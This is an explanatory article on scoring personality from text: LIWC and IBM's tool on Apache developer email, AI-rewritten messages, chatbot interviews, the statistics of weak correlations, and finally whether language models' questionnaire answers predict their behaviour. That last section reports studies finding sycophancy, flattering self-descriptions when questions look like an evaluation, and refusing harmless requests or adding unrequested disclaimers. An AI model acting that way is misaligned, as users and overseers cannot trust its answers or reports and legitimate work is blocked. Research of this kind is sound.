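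One of the 19 correlations, LIWC's −.33 for extraversion, differs significantly from zero, but chance would produce about one such result in 19. The correlation also shrinks to −.15 when calculated from ranks, so a few unusual developers probably account for much of it.

IBM had reported an average correlation of about .33 between its service's scores and self-reports for English text. The service did worse on these cleaned emails. The study is large enough that the intervals around all five of IBM's correlations in the table exclude .33, with upper limits between .13 and .29.

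### What the cleaning removed

Calefato and Lanubile's cleaning deleted stopwords such as "I", "we", "the" and "not". This removes all or most of the words in four of the six best-supported LIWC markers of emotional stability: "I" words, pronouns in general, articles and negations. It also raises the percentage for every remaining category, since stopwords make up roughly half of ordinary English text. Yarkoni's weights came from blogs that still contained these words, so they don't suit text without them.

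The deletion is a less convincing explanation for the poor scores on conscientiousness and agreeableness. The best markers of those traits are anger, swearing and emotion words. Most of these words stay in the text, yet LIWC's scores for the two traits were no better.

The researchers calculated the LIWC scores by applying Yarkoni's formulas to the percentages and rescaling the results to run from 1 to 5, but they do not say whether they standardised the percentages first. Without that step, common categories dominate the sum. The average LIWC score for openness was 1.67, while the developers' average self-rating was 4.31. This gap makes LIWC's average error for openness very large, but it cannot explain the low correlation, because adding a constant to everyone's score does not change a correlation.

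The result is therefore good evidence against using these four tools without modification on heavily cleaned email, but weak evidence about how well LIWC could infer personality from the full text of a colleague's messages. Even with the full text, correlations much larger than the small ones found elsewhere are unlikely.

### How a different tool changes the findings

Several researchers had used such tools to study how personality affects programmers' work. Calefato and Lanubile repeated two of these studies, replacing IBM's scores with LIWC's and keeping the rest of the analysis the same.

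The first, by Iyer and colleagues in 2019, covered about 500,000 pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a member of the project accepts or rejects. The table shows odds ratios for the person who proposed the change. A value above 1 means that people who scored higher on a trait had more of their changes accepted.

| Trait of the proposer | With IBM's scores | With LIWC's scores |
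|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Extraversion | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| Agreeableness | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Conscientious programmers seem slightly more successful when personality is scored with IBM's tool, but clearly less successful when it is scored with LIWC. The result for extraversion also reverses. The researchers had to rebuild the dataset, but that doesn't explain the reversals, because the results for technical and social factors, such as a proposer's earlier contact with the project, hardly changed. Calefato and Lanubile write that they could not confirm any of the findings about specific traits. That is a little too harsh, because openness was still positively associated with success.

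The second study was Calefato and Lanubile's earlier work with Bogdan Vasilescu on 211 Apache developers. With IBM's scores, developers who scored higher on openness had been more likely to become contributors, but with LIWC's scores no trait made a difference. Three of the six original findings held up, but all three were findings of no difference, for example between core developers and occasional contributors, and two scores that measured nothing would also agree on those.

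With half a million pull requests, even tiny effects become statistically significant, so a large sample does not make up for a bad measure. If the LIWC score partly reflects what kind of project someone works on, the analysis will produce a precise "effect of conscientiousness" that is actually an effect of project type.

### What else shapes a work message

Much of the wording of a work message comes from the job. Topic alone can identify a writer. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested a program trained to recognise authors on articles by 25 Reuters journalists, who each covered a fixed subject area. The program picked the right journalist for 71 percent of the articles. It still did so for 70 percent after an AI assistant had thoroughly rewritten them, because the subjects were the same. An accountant and a nurse are at least as easy to tell apart by their writing,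 and a personality score will pick up some of that difference.

Differences between job roles can also make a worthless score look valid, as group differences may have done in the interviews with firefighters and students. Calefato and Lanubile cite questionnaire research at a large software company in which managers were more extraverted and conscientious than other staff. A tool that gives high extraversion scores to anyone who writes about meetings could look valid across the company but be useless within a team of programmers.

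The same problem affects some published findings. Licorish and MacDonell ran LIWC on the messages of 146 people in IBM software projects, and those in key positions for spreading knowledge appeared more open to experience. They may have been more open, but they may also have spent more of their time explaining things, which requires a different vocabulary.

Rank and recipient probably also distort trait scores from work email, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. A team leader often says "we" because speaking for the team is part of the job, while a junior employee reporting on a task has more reason to say "I". Most people also write differently to a client, a friend at work and their manager. A manager who scores the messages in their own inbox has only those that colleagues chose to send to their boss.

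A workplace's norms for writing can remove the markers. The Apache projects, for example, share a code of conduct that covers written communication, and their mailing lists are public. If these conditions keep people from swearing or venting anger, the best markers of low agreeableness will be rare even among disagreeable developers.

Some of the Apache developers were also writing in a second language, and Calefato and Lanubile suggest that a limited vocabulary may have hidden signs of their personality. It could also create false signs, because the best-supported LIWC marker of openness is the use of words longer than six letters. A curious engineer with limited English may therefore get a low openness score.

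Norms based on people who do the same job and write to the same kinds of recipients would help, but most companies have few such people, so the percentiles would be imprecise.

### Messages written with an AI assistant

An AI assistant may also have chosen many of the words in a colleague's writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects signs of personality. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 2,348 essays whose writers had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. They also trained classifiers on the original essays to sort writers into high and low on each trait.

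The classifiers' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was .658 on the original essays and .602 on the polished ones. Random guessing would have scored .514, so polishing removed about 40 percent of the classifiers' advantage over guessing.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that polishing removes many well-known links between words and traits, but their evidence for this is weaker. They count a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant. For example, the correlation between pronouns and extraversion barely fell, from .064 to .055. The correlation between negative-emotion words and neuroticism was .19 before polishing and .20 after.

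Polishing also led the classifiers to rate writers as more agreeable, more open and less extraverted than they were. If one colleague uses a writing assistant and another does not, some of the difference between their agreeableness scores may come from the software. For example, an assistant might change an employee's "this is wrong, fix it" to "Thank you for your work on this, could you take another look?", which could raise the employee's agreeableness score without any change in personality.

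Polishing by a language model may remove more signs of personality from work email than from essays. An essay's content can still reveal personality after polishing, but routine email recounts less. Malik and Awan measured the loss of personal style in emails by 20 Enron employees. Their author-recognition program identified the right employee for 71 percent of the original emails, but for only 19 percent after a small language model had rewritten them to be clearer and more professional. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Commercial assistants had about the same effect as the small model.

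Full rewriting by the assistant reduced the accuracy of a simpler recognition program by 29 percentage points, while correcting only grammar and spelling reduced it by about 4, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not save most of the personal style.

More text did not help much either. In a test with 20 bloggers, Malik and Awan could identify the author every time from eight original posts, but with rewritten posts the success rate levelled off at about half. This weakens the case for collecting more messages, the usual remedy for an unreliable text score. However, a habit that identifies someone, such as an unusual use of commas, may not reveal anything about their personality, so Sourati's smaller losses are the better guide to trait scores, even though they come from essays.

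Editing an assistant's draft restores only part of the writer's style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until they sounded like themselves. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, but the results were still closer to the AI's style than to their unaided writing. Participants nonetheless rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing. A colleague can therefore sincerely believe that an email is in their own voice when much of its wording came from the assistant. Style mattered to the participants in these texts, so people probably edit a routine status update less.

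### Interviews with a chatbot

An employer can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, built a chatbot that asks 15 questions about past behaviour at work, three for each Big Five trait. They tried it on 130 students and 88 working adults, who typed their answers and filled in a personality questionnaire. Three trained raters scored each answer against written descriptions of low, middling and high answers. The table shows how these scores correlated with the self-reports.

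| Trait | Students | Working adults |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .29 | .36 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .28 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | under .01 |
| Emotional stability | .18 | .07 |
| Openness | .14 | .14 |

The results for agreeableness are better than any in the Apache study and about as high as the agreement between a person's self-ratings and a friend's ratings of them. The results for conscientiousness vary considerably between groups.

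Short answers may have reduced the ratings' agreement with self-reports. Participants typed an average of 48 words per question, while people in an earlier Swiss study spoke 166 words per question to human interviewers. In that study, the interviewers' ratings correlated with self-reports at .18 for agreeableness and .45 for extraversion. Agreement was therefore better with the longer answers for extraversion but not for agreeableness. The chatbot never asked anyone to expand on a short answer, which kept the interviews comparable.

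A language model, Llama 3.1, then scored the same answers using the same written descriptions. Averaged over the traits, its scores correlated .68 with the human ratings among the students and .73 among the working adults. Its scores matched the human ratings much more closely than those ratings matched the writers' self-reports, as was also true of the models that scored answers to open-ended questionnaires. It also had trouble separating the traits. By one of the study's measures, the scoring method influenced the scores more than the trait did, so an applicant who gave consistently impressive answers might have received high scores on every trait.

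Sylvara and colleagues found some evidence that the scores add information beyond what a questionnaire provides. The language model's agreeableness scores explained an extra 4 percent of the variance in helpful behaviour at work among the students and 8 percent among the working adults. No machine score improved the prediction of job performance. The researchers ran 120 such tests, and about 20 were significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance, so some of the effects are probably real. But participants reported all the outcomes themselves, and supervisors' ratings would be a better measure.

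None of the participants was applying for a job. Real applicants have an incentive to describe themselves at their best, and in a typed interview they can also paste in answers from an AI assistant. Interviewers have always had to deal with flattering self-descriptions, but pasted answers are a worse problem for typed interviews because the employer can't tell who wrote the text it is scoring.

### Commercial profilers and the law

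IBM's figure of .33 came from an internal assessment. In November 2020, IBM announced it would retire Personality Insights at the end of 2021. Studies that used the service are now hard to repeat with the original tool, and a company that based hiring decisions on its scores would have had to start again with another vendor.

Other vendors sell personality predictions to recruiters. An outside audit in 2022 checked whether applicants' scores from two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal, changed with the file format or the source of the text. A usable score should stay the same when a résumé is saved in another format, because the format has no bearing on personality. Both systems were substantially unstable, and the auditors concluded that neither could count as a valid test. Such an audit needs no questionnaires or performance records, so an employer can run a simple version before buying.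 Passing it would show that the scores are stable but wouldn't establish that they are valid.

In the European Union, two laws restrict this kind of scoring. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, treats automated evaluation of a worker's personal characteristics as profiling. Employers need a lawful basis for it, must inform workers, and generally can't leave serious decisions, such as dismissals, entirely to software. The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or assign tasks according to personal traits. High-risk systems carry duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on AI systems that infer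 workers' emotions took effect on 2 February 2025, but the Commission's guidelines limit it to biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover the wording of an email.

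## What a weak correlation can say about one person

A vendor can truthfully say that its text scores correlate with personality even if they are wrong about most of the people they single out. A correlation describes a whole group, but a manager assessing one colleague needs to know how often the scores are wrong about individuals.

Converting a correlation into an error rate requires an assumption, usually that the score and the trait are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that trait levels among people with the same score also follow a bell curve, with the same spread at every score. This is a reasonable approximation for questionnaires and for text scores that combine many categories. It is a poor one for single rare categories such as swear words, because most short texts contain none and a few contain several.

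### How much a score narrows the guess

In *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, LIWC's categories explain 5.1 percent of the variance in personality traits, which corresponds to a correlation of √.051, or about .23. Among people with the same score, the spread of the trait is √(1 − .051), or .974, times its spread in the whole population. Knowing someone's score therefore narrows the range of likely trait levels by only 2.6 percent.

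Suppose agreeableness has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Before seeing any text, a manager can be 95 percent sure that a colleague scores between about 30 and 70. If the colleague's text score is one standard deviation below average, the best guess falls to about 48 and the range becomes 29 to 67.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, object to judging a correlation by the variance it explains, because squaring the correlation makes it look too small. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much, and its correlation with the payoff is twice as large (.89 against .45), but it "explains" four times as much variance. The objection is fair, so we should check whether the score looks more useful when the manager doesn't need to predict someone's exact level.

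### Ranking two colleagues

The manager might only want to know which of two colleagues is more agreeable. If they are a random pair, the chance that the one with the higher text score is also higher on the trait is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from the differences between two people's scores and between their trait levels, which are also jointly normal with the same correlation *r*. After suitable rescaling, each pair of people can be plotted as a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of a circle. The ranking is wrong when the two differences have opposite signs, which is true for a share arccos(r)/π of the directions. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

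*CL*, a teaching handout from East Carolina University, illustrates what a correlation means for individuals with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63 percent chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. A text score that correlates .23 with a personality trait has a 57 percent chance of ranking two colleagues correctly on that trait, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

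Vendors can make the same correlation look better with a popular conversion of *r* to a success rate of 50 + 100r/2 percent, which is 65 percent for a correlation of .30. The conversion is correct when the score and the outcome each have only two equally common values, such as alive and dead. Personality traits are continuous, and Funder and Ozer note that dividing by 3 instead of 2 gives a closer approximation for continuous variables. This gives 60 percent, which agrees with the formula above.

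### Flagging the most extreme scorers

A company might instead flag the 10 percent of employees with the lowest agreeableness scores, hoping to find the 10 percent who are least agreeable. Bell curves are symmetrical, so the error rates are the same for the highest scorers, and the formula is easier to write for them. The cut-off for the top tenth is *z* = 1.28 standard deviations above average. People with a score of *s* have an average trait level of *rs* and a spread of √(1 − r²), so the share of them above the cut-off on the trait is Φ((rs − z)/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. Averaging this share over everyone with a score above the cut-off gives the proportion of correct flags:

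(1/0.10) × ∫ φ(s) Φ((rs − z)/√(1 − r²)) ds, for *s* from *z* upwards

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, use the same method and publish code for it. Their results for the top tenth are 15 percent at a correlation of .14 and 25 percent at .36, consistent with the figures below.

| Correlation | Range of likely trait levels narrower by | Two colleagues ranked correctly | Correct flags |
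|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| .10 | 0.5% | 53% | 13% |
| .23 | 2.6% | 57% | 18% |
| .30 | 4.6% | 60% | 22% |
| .40 | 8.3% | 63% | 27% |

A correlation of .10 is typical of a good single marker, such as anger words. The row for .30 matches the average in *Digital data and personality*, a meta-analysis that includes 42 studies of computer predictions from people's digital data. Only the better results from language models, mostly on personal accounts, reach .40.

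If a company of 1,000 people flagged the 100 employees with the lowest scores on a measure that correlates .23 with agreeableness, it would catch 18 of the 100 least agreeable employees and miss the other 82. About 34 of the flagged employees would be more agreeable than the company average.

### Base rates

When a trait is rarer, a larger share of the flags for it are wrong. Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point about clinical psychologists' tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate (how common a condition is) alone. They added that published studies of tests almost never reported base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test was useful.

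Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the test's accuracy. If *P* is the base rate, *h* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and *f* is the share of people without it whom the test also flags, then:

probability of the condition after a flag = Ph / (Ph + (1 − P)f)

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gives the example of a test that detects 80 percent of patients with brain damage and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others, in a hospital where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, the test correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 135, so a flagged patient has only a 37 percent chance of having brain damage, even though the test is far more accurate than any text score.

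Using a valid test can even lead to more mistakes than using no test. In another of Meehl's examples, the test detects 85 percent of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest, and the base rate is again 10 percent. Among 1,000 patients it makes 150 errors, while a clinician who assumed that nobody was psychotic would make 100. This comparison treats missed cases and false alarms as equally serious. A doctor may accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous illness, but a manager who wrongly labels a colleague as disagreeable can do real harm.

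People easily mistake the chance of a sign given a trait for the chance of the trait given the sign. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts how Meehl and Rosen saw colleagues make this mistake in diagnosis. A manager makes it by reasoning that because disagreeable people swear, a colleague who swears must be disagreeable.

For the text score with a correlation of .23, *h* is about .18 and *f* about .09 when the target is the least agreeable tenth. Since *h* is twice *f*, a flag doubles the odds that a person is in that tenth, from 1:9 to 2:9. If the target is instead the least agreeable 1 percent, the same flag catches 24 percent of them and about 10 percent of everyone else, and a flagged person has a 2.4 percent chance of being one of them. The same arithmetic limits tests for rare behaviour in AI systems.

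### A team of eight

Suppose the manager runs the profiler on a team of eight people drawn at random from the population behind the norms. The chance that it flags at least one of them as in the lowest tenth for agreeableness is 1 − .9⁸, or 57 percent, even if the scores are unrelated to personality. The chance that nobody on the team is in the most disagreeable 1 percent is .99⁸, or 92 percent. Across 100 such teams, the profiler would flag about 80 of the 800 people. About eight of the 800 would be in the most disagreeable 1 percent, and the profiler would flag about two of those eight.

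The manager might instead ignore the flags and pick the lowest scorer. If scores and agreeableness are jointly normal, that person has about a 20 percent chance of being the least agreeable of the eight, compared with 12.5 percent for someone picked at random.

Bayes' rule lets the manager combine the flag with other evidence. If complaints from several clients have already led the manager to think a colleague has a 50 percent chance of being in the least agreeable tenth, a flag raises that to 67 percent. But most of that 67 percent comes from the complaints. The flag adds evidence only if it is independent of the complaints, given the colleague's true agreeableness. If the clients complained about angry emails and those same emails lowered the score, the manager is counting the same evidence twice.

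### Testing many markers on one person

A detailed report on one colleague may list every word category in which the colleague is unusual. On a bell curve, 4.6 percent of people are more than two standard deviations from the average, so the average person will be that unusual in about 2.4 of the meta-analysis's 52 categories. If the categories were independent, 91 percent of people would be that unusual in at least one, and a typical person's most extreme category would be about 2.5 standard deviations from the average. The categories overlap, so the unusual results are concentrated in fewer people, but the average is still 2.4 per person.

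A team of eight therefore produces about 19 striking results. One colleague might use many words about death and another hardly any about family. Each result correctly describes the messages, and readers can easily think of a story to explain it. But the report shows these results because they are extreme, which is partly due to chance. In the Serbian essays, the average category had a reliability of .16 for a single text. A writer who scored 2.5 standard deviations above average in one essay would be expected to score only 0.4 standard deviations above average in the next.

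The problem gets worse if the analyst looks for unusual words first and chooses the trait afterwards. At least one of the 260 possible links between word categories and traits will nearly always support what the manager already believed. In a fair test, the analyst would name the category and the trait in advance and check the link on new messages.

### Why a profile can feel accurate

A manager's sense that a profile sounds right is weak evidence that it is accurate, even if the colleague it describes agrees. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students in an introductory course a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions and promised each a personality sketch. A week later, they received typed sketches with their names on them. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical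 of yourself." Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

Before the students compared their sketches, they rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch described them and how well the questionnaire revealed personality. The sketch averaged 4.3, with 34 of the 39 students giving it a 4 or 5. The questionnaire also averaged 4.3, although Forer had not used their answers. On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. The one student who accepted only five statements gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4.

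The students may have been right about themselves, since most people criticise themselves and sometimes doubt their decisions. Their mistake was to credit the test, because a description that fits nearly everyone doesn't show that the test can tell people apart. Meehl proposed the name "Barnum effect" for this kind of success, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Meehl also warned that a report can hide a doubtful claim among safe ones. A profile that describes a colleague as "usually cooperative, but direct under pressure, and low in agreeableness" may seem convincing because its first two statements fit most people.

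Forer argued that a person's agreement with a profile is meaningful only if the predictions differ from person to person. A team could check whether its eight profiles differ in this way by removing the names and asking each member to pick out their own. If the profiles contained nothing specific to each person, about one member would pick correctly by luck. If five or six picked correctly, the profiles would at least reflect how people see themselves.

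### When weak correlations are useful

Researchers have good reason not to dismiss small correlations. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that differences in skill among major-league baseball players explain about 0.3 percent of the variance in a single turn at bat, a correlation of less than .06. Psychologists at Yale had guessed 25 percent. Skill still matters because a regular player bats about 550 times a season and the luck largely cancels out. With Abelson's figures, the correlation between skill and a season's batting average is about .80.

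Funder and Ozer apply this reasoning to personality. Agreeableness might barely affect whether one conversation goes well, but a student who has 20 conversations a day has 550 in less than a month. This is a plausible argument that traits matter in the long run, but it doesn't help a manager who has only a text score, because it is about the effects of a person's actual agreeableness.

Scoring more messages doesn't cancel all the errors either, because a programmer's "kill" counts as anger every time. Abelson made an exception for summary measures of personality traits, which don't accumulate across occasions because they already summarise many of them.

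Errors in individual scores cancel out when averaged across many people. Suppose two divisions of 1,000 employees differ by half a standard deviation in average agreeableness. With a correlation of .23, their average text scores should differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. That is 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so a researcher would probably detect it. With eight people in each group, the standard error would be more than four times as large as the expected difference. Even the larger comparison works only if the words relate to agreeableness in the same way in both divisions, which is unlikely if only one of them handles complaints.

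A weak score can also be useful across many decisions. If an employer picks the top tenth of applicants on a score that correlates .23 with a trait, those picked will average 0.4 standard deviations above the average of all applicants on that trait. This helps an employer that hires hundreds of people, provided the trait matters for the job and the score adds information that the employer's interviews and questionnaires don't already provide. The employer must also be able to tolerate many individual mistakes, since 82 percent of those picked will not be in the top tenth on the trait.

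Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, argue that anyone who claims such benefits should support them with evidence, or at least with reasoning that could be proved wrong. They also warn that in large psychological datasets nearly all variables correlate slightly with each other, perhaps by as much as .10 in some fields. Most of the best-supported LIWC markers correlate with personality traits about that strongly. A significant correlation in a large sample is therefore not enough, and a vendor should have to show that its product improves decisions in a workplace like the buyer's.

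The individual colleague gets none of these benefits. An employer's mistakes about different people partly offset one another in its overall results, but a person with a misleading score isn't helped by someone else's accurate one. If the employer uses that score both to assign projects and to decide on promotion, the same error counts against that person twice.

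## Whether a language model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Language models readily fill in personality questionnaires and give nearly the same answers each time, but their Big Five scores have so far predicted almost nothing about what they do in other tasks. Their answers to questions about one specific behaviour have been better predictors, mostly when researchers tested that behaviour in the same conversation.

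### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Researchers put a questionnaire item into the model's prompt and ask for a number. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If a reply contained anything other than a number, the program sent the item again. Each trait score is the average of 8 to 10 items, with scores reversed for items that describe the opposite of the trait. A language model's output is partly random, so the researchers repeated the questionnaire 20 times and averaged the results.

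| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.1 standard deviations above the human average on openness, 1.6 above on conscientiousness and 1.1 below on neuroticism. A person with these scores would seem curious, diligent and calm.

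The models' scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.39, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people. Sakai and colleagues take the difference as a sign that each model has a stable personality score. But each model's figure is the spread among its own repeated answers, so it should be compared with the spread from one person answering the same questionnaire 20 times, not the spread among many different people.

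Sakai and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5 may score higher on conscientiousness than earlier models because it makes fewer factual errors. Their experiment doesn't test this. Training could have changed how GPT-5 describes itself without changing how carefully it works.

Some researchers present each item in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this 30 times per item. For seven models, Contreras could also obtain the probability of each possible answer, which gives the average that endless repetition would produce. This average correlated .999 with the average over 30 runs, so 30 runs remove nearly all the random error, but not any bias that affects every run.

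### The case that the scores measure something

Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) and published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They found that some models' personality test scores were reliable and valid with particular prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow users' requests. They could also shift a model's writing towards a chosen personality profile.

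Their validity tests relied on prompts that gave the model different identities. With its default settings, a model gives nearly the same scores every time, so there is almost no variation to correlate with anything else. Prompting it to answer as a hundred different characters produces a hundred different profiles. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that trait scores obtained this way can predict how the model performs on a later task.

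Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, used a similar method with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. They gave each model short descriptions of 100 different characters, adding a sentence or two to make each character more or less depressed, anxious or angry. In large instruction-tuned models, the scores moved in the expected direction 98 to 100 percent of the time when the added description was strong, and 95 to 97 percent when it described the opposite tendency. Most models had alphas of around .8, about the same as people's.

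The inventory also has scales for detecting careless or uniform answers, and these worked on models too. They flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had agreed with 96 percent of the statements. Anyone who evaluates a model with a questionnaire should include a similar check.

These results show that a model can consistently apply a description from its prompt. If the prompt describes someone with compulsions, the model will agree with statements about compulsions, much as an actor can answer questions in character. The alphas may be high because a single description affects all the related answers. But the evaluator wants to know about the chatbot that users will meet, which usually has no such description in its prompt.

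Vasiliuk and colleagues also report that some scales correlated strongly with models' results on tests of safety and reasoning. This evidence is potentially more useful because the tests are separate from the questionnaire. But one of these scales was Family Problems, and a language model has no family, so the scale must measure something else in models. The researchers also compared 18 scales with the tests, so some of the strong correlations could be due to chance.

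### Biases in the answers

GPT-5's profile is close to the one most people would like to have. Psychologists call the tendency to give flattering answers social desirability bias, and Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found it in models' Big Five answers in 2024. Contreras, reviewing this work, describes the bias as stronger in more capable models. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* describes similar earlier findings for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, whose answers became more flattering when the questions were recognisably part of an evaluation.

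The most agreeable model would still get the highest agreeableness score if every model's self-description were too favourable by the same amount. But if this bias is larger in newer models, a comparison between an old model and a new one partly measures the difference in bias. The rise in conscientiousness scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could be an example.

Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models' scores also change when researchers reorder the answer options or reword the items. For example, if a model tends to pick the first option, listing "strongly agree" first will raise its score on items where agreement counts towards the trait, even though the model hasn't changed.

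Some models also agree with almost any questionnaire item. A model that answers 4 to both "talkative" and "reserved" averages 3 on extraversion, because "reserved" is reverse-scored and its 4 becomes a 2. A moderately sociable person who answers 3 to both gets the same average. GPT-5's extraversion score of 3.10 could come from either pattern, and only the answers to individual items would show which.

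A deeper problem is that models' answers may not form five traits at all. In *Challenging the validity of personality tests for large language models* (2025), Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues tested whether models' answers fall into the same five groups as people's. Later reviews report that they do not. Contreras summarises this and related research as showing that the items fail to group into the Big Five and that the trait structure found in people fits models' answers poorly, even when alpha is high.

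A scale can have a high alpha despite this failure. If a model's answers mostly vary along a single dimension from flattering to unflattering, items will correlate both within and across scales. Each scale then looks reliable, even though "agreeableness" and "conscientiousness" measure the same thing. Peereboom and colleagues go further, arguing that human traits may not meaningfully apply to language models.

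### Traits and behaviour in the same models

A biased score could still be useful if it predicted behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then completed tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, so turning over more cards meant taking more risk.
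- A word-association task measured social bias, for instance whether the model linked names typical of one ethnic group with pleasant words.
- The model answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. This gave two measures of honesty: whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether the two ratings agreed.
- The model answered moral dilemmas, then answered them again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion. Changing the answer to match the user counted as sycophancy.

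The researchers ran the full procedure 27 times per model, varying the system prompt and the amount of randomness. They then checked whether trait scores predicted behaviour in the same direction as they do in people.

About 24 percent of the links between self-reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5 percent expected by chance. But only 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction seen in humans, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. An evaluator therefore could not have used a high agreeableness score to predict whether a model would be more or less sycophantic.

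The largest Qwen model did better, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction, and was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o reached 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, but their confidence intervals included 50 percent.

Even in people, personality only weakly predicts behaviour on a single task. Models with human-like traits would therefore also have shown weak links between self-description and behaviour, but more of those links should have been in the expected direction.

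The test also depended on differences between runs of the same model, but instruction-tuned models describe themselves almost identically on each run, and scores that hardly vary can't predict much. The evaluator instead wants to know whether a chatbot that describes itself as more careful than its competitors really is, which requires a comparison between models.

Han and colleagues also compared six models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and did so more consistently. Training a model to be a pleasant assistant therefore also seems to make it describe itself as pleasant. Whether the training changes the model's behaviour as much as its self-description is a separate question.

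### Changing the self-description

One way to test whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour is to change the self-description and see whether the behaviour changes too. Han and colleagues prompted the models to adopt an agreeable or self-disciplined persona. The agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness, but its effect on sycophancy was weak and depended on the persona's wording. The self-disciplined persona raised self-reported self-regulation without clearly changing how many cards the models turned over.

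Sakai and colleagues found a clearer effect on behaviour when they had three models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. They set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 in the prompt. A higher agreeableness setting made all three models cooperate more, while the other traits had little effect.

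The results are easier to reconcile if a persona works as an instruction. "Agreeable" means something close to "cooperative", so a high agreeableness setting is a fairly direct instruction to cooperate in the game. It is a much vaguer guide to answering a moral dilemma.

Another of Sakai's experiments supports this reading. The researchers told each model its own measured trait scores, unaltered, and all three models cooperated more than they had without them. If the scores had already described how the models played, stating them in the prompt should have made little difference.

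### A questionnaire written for language models

Big Five scores might fail to predict models' behaviour because the Big Five describe people. Contreras tested this by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses.

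Contreras gave the statements to 25 models from 17 developers and used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose scores rose and fell together across the models. The analysis produced five groups, containing 100 statements in total, that were excellent by the usual internal standards. Their alphas ranged from .930 to .974, and the same groups appeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs.

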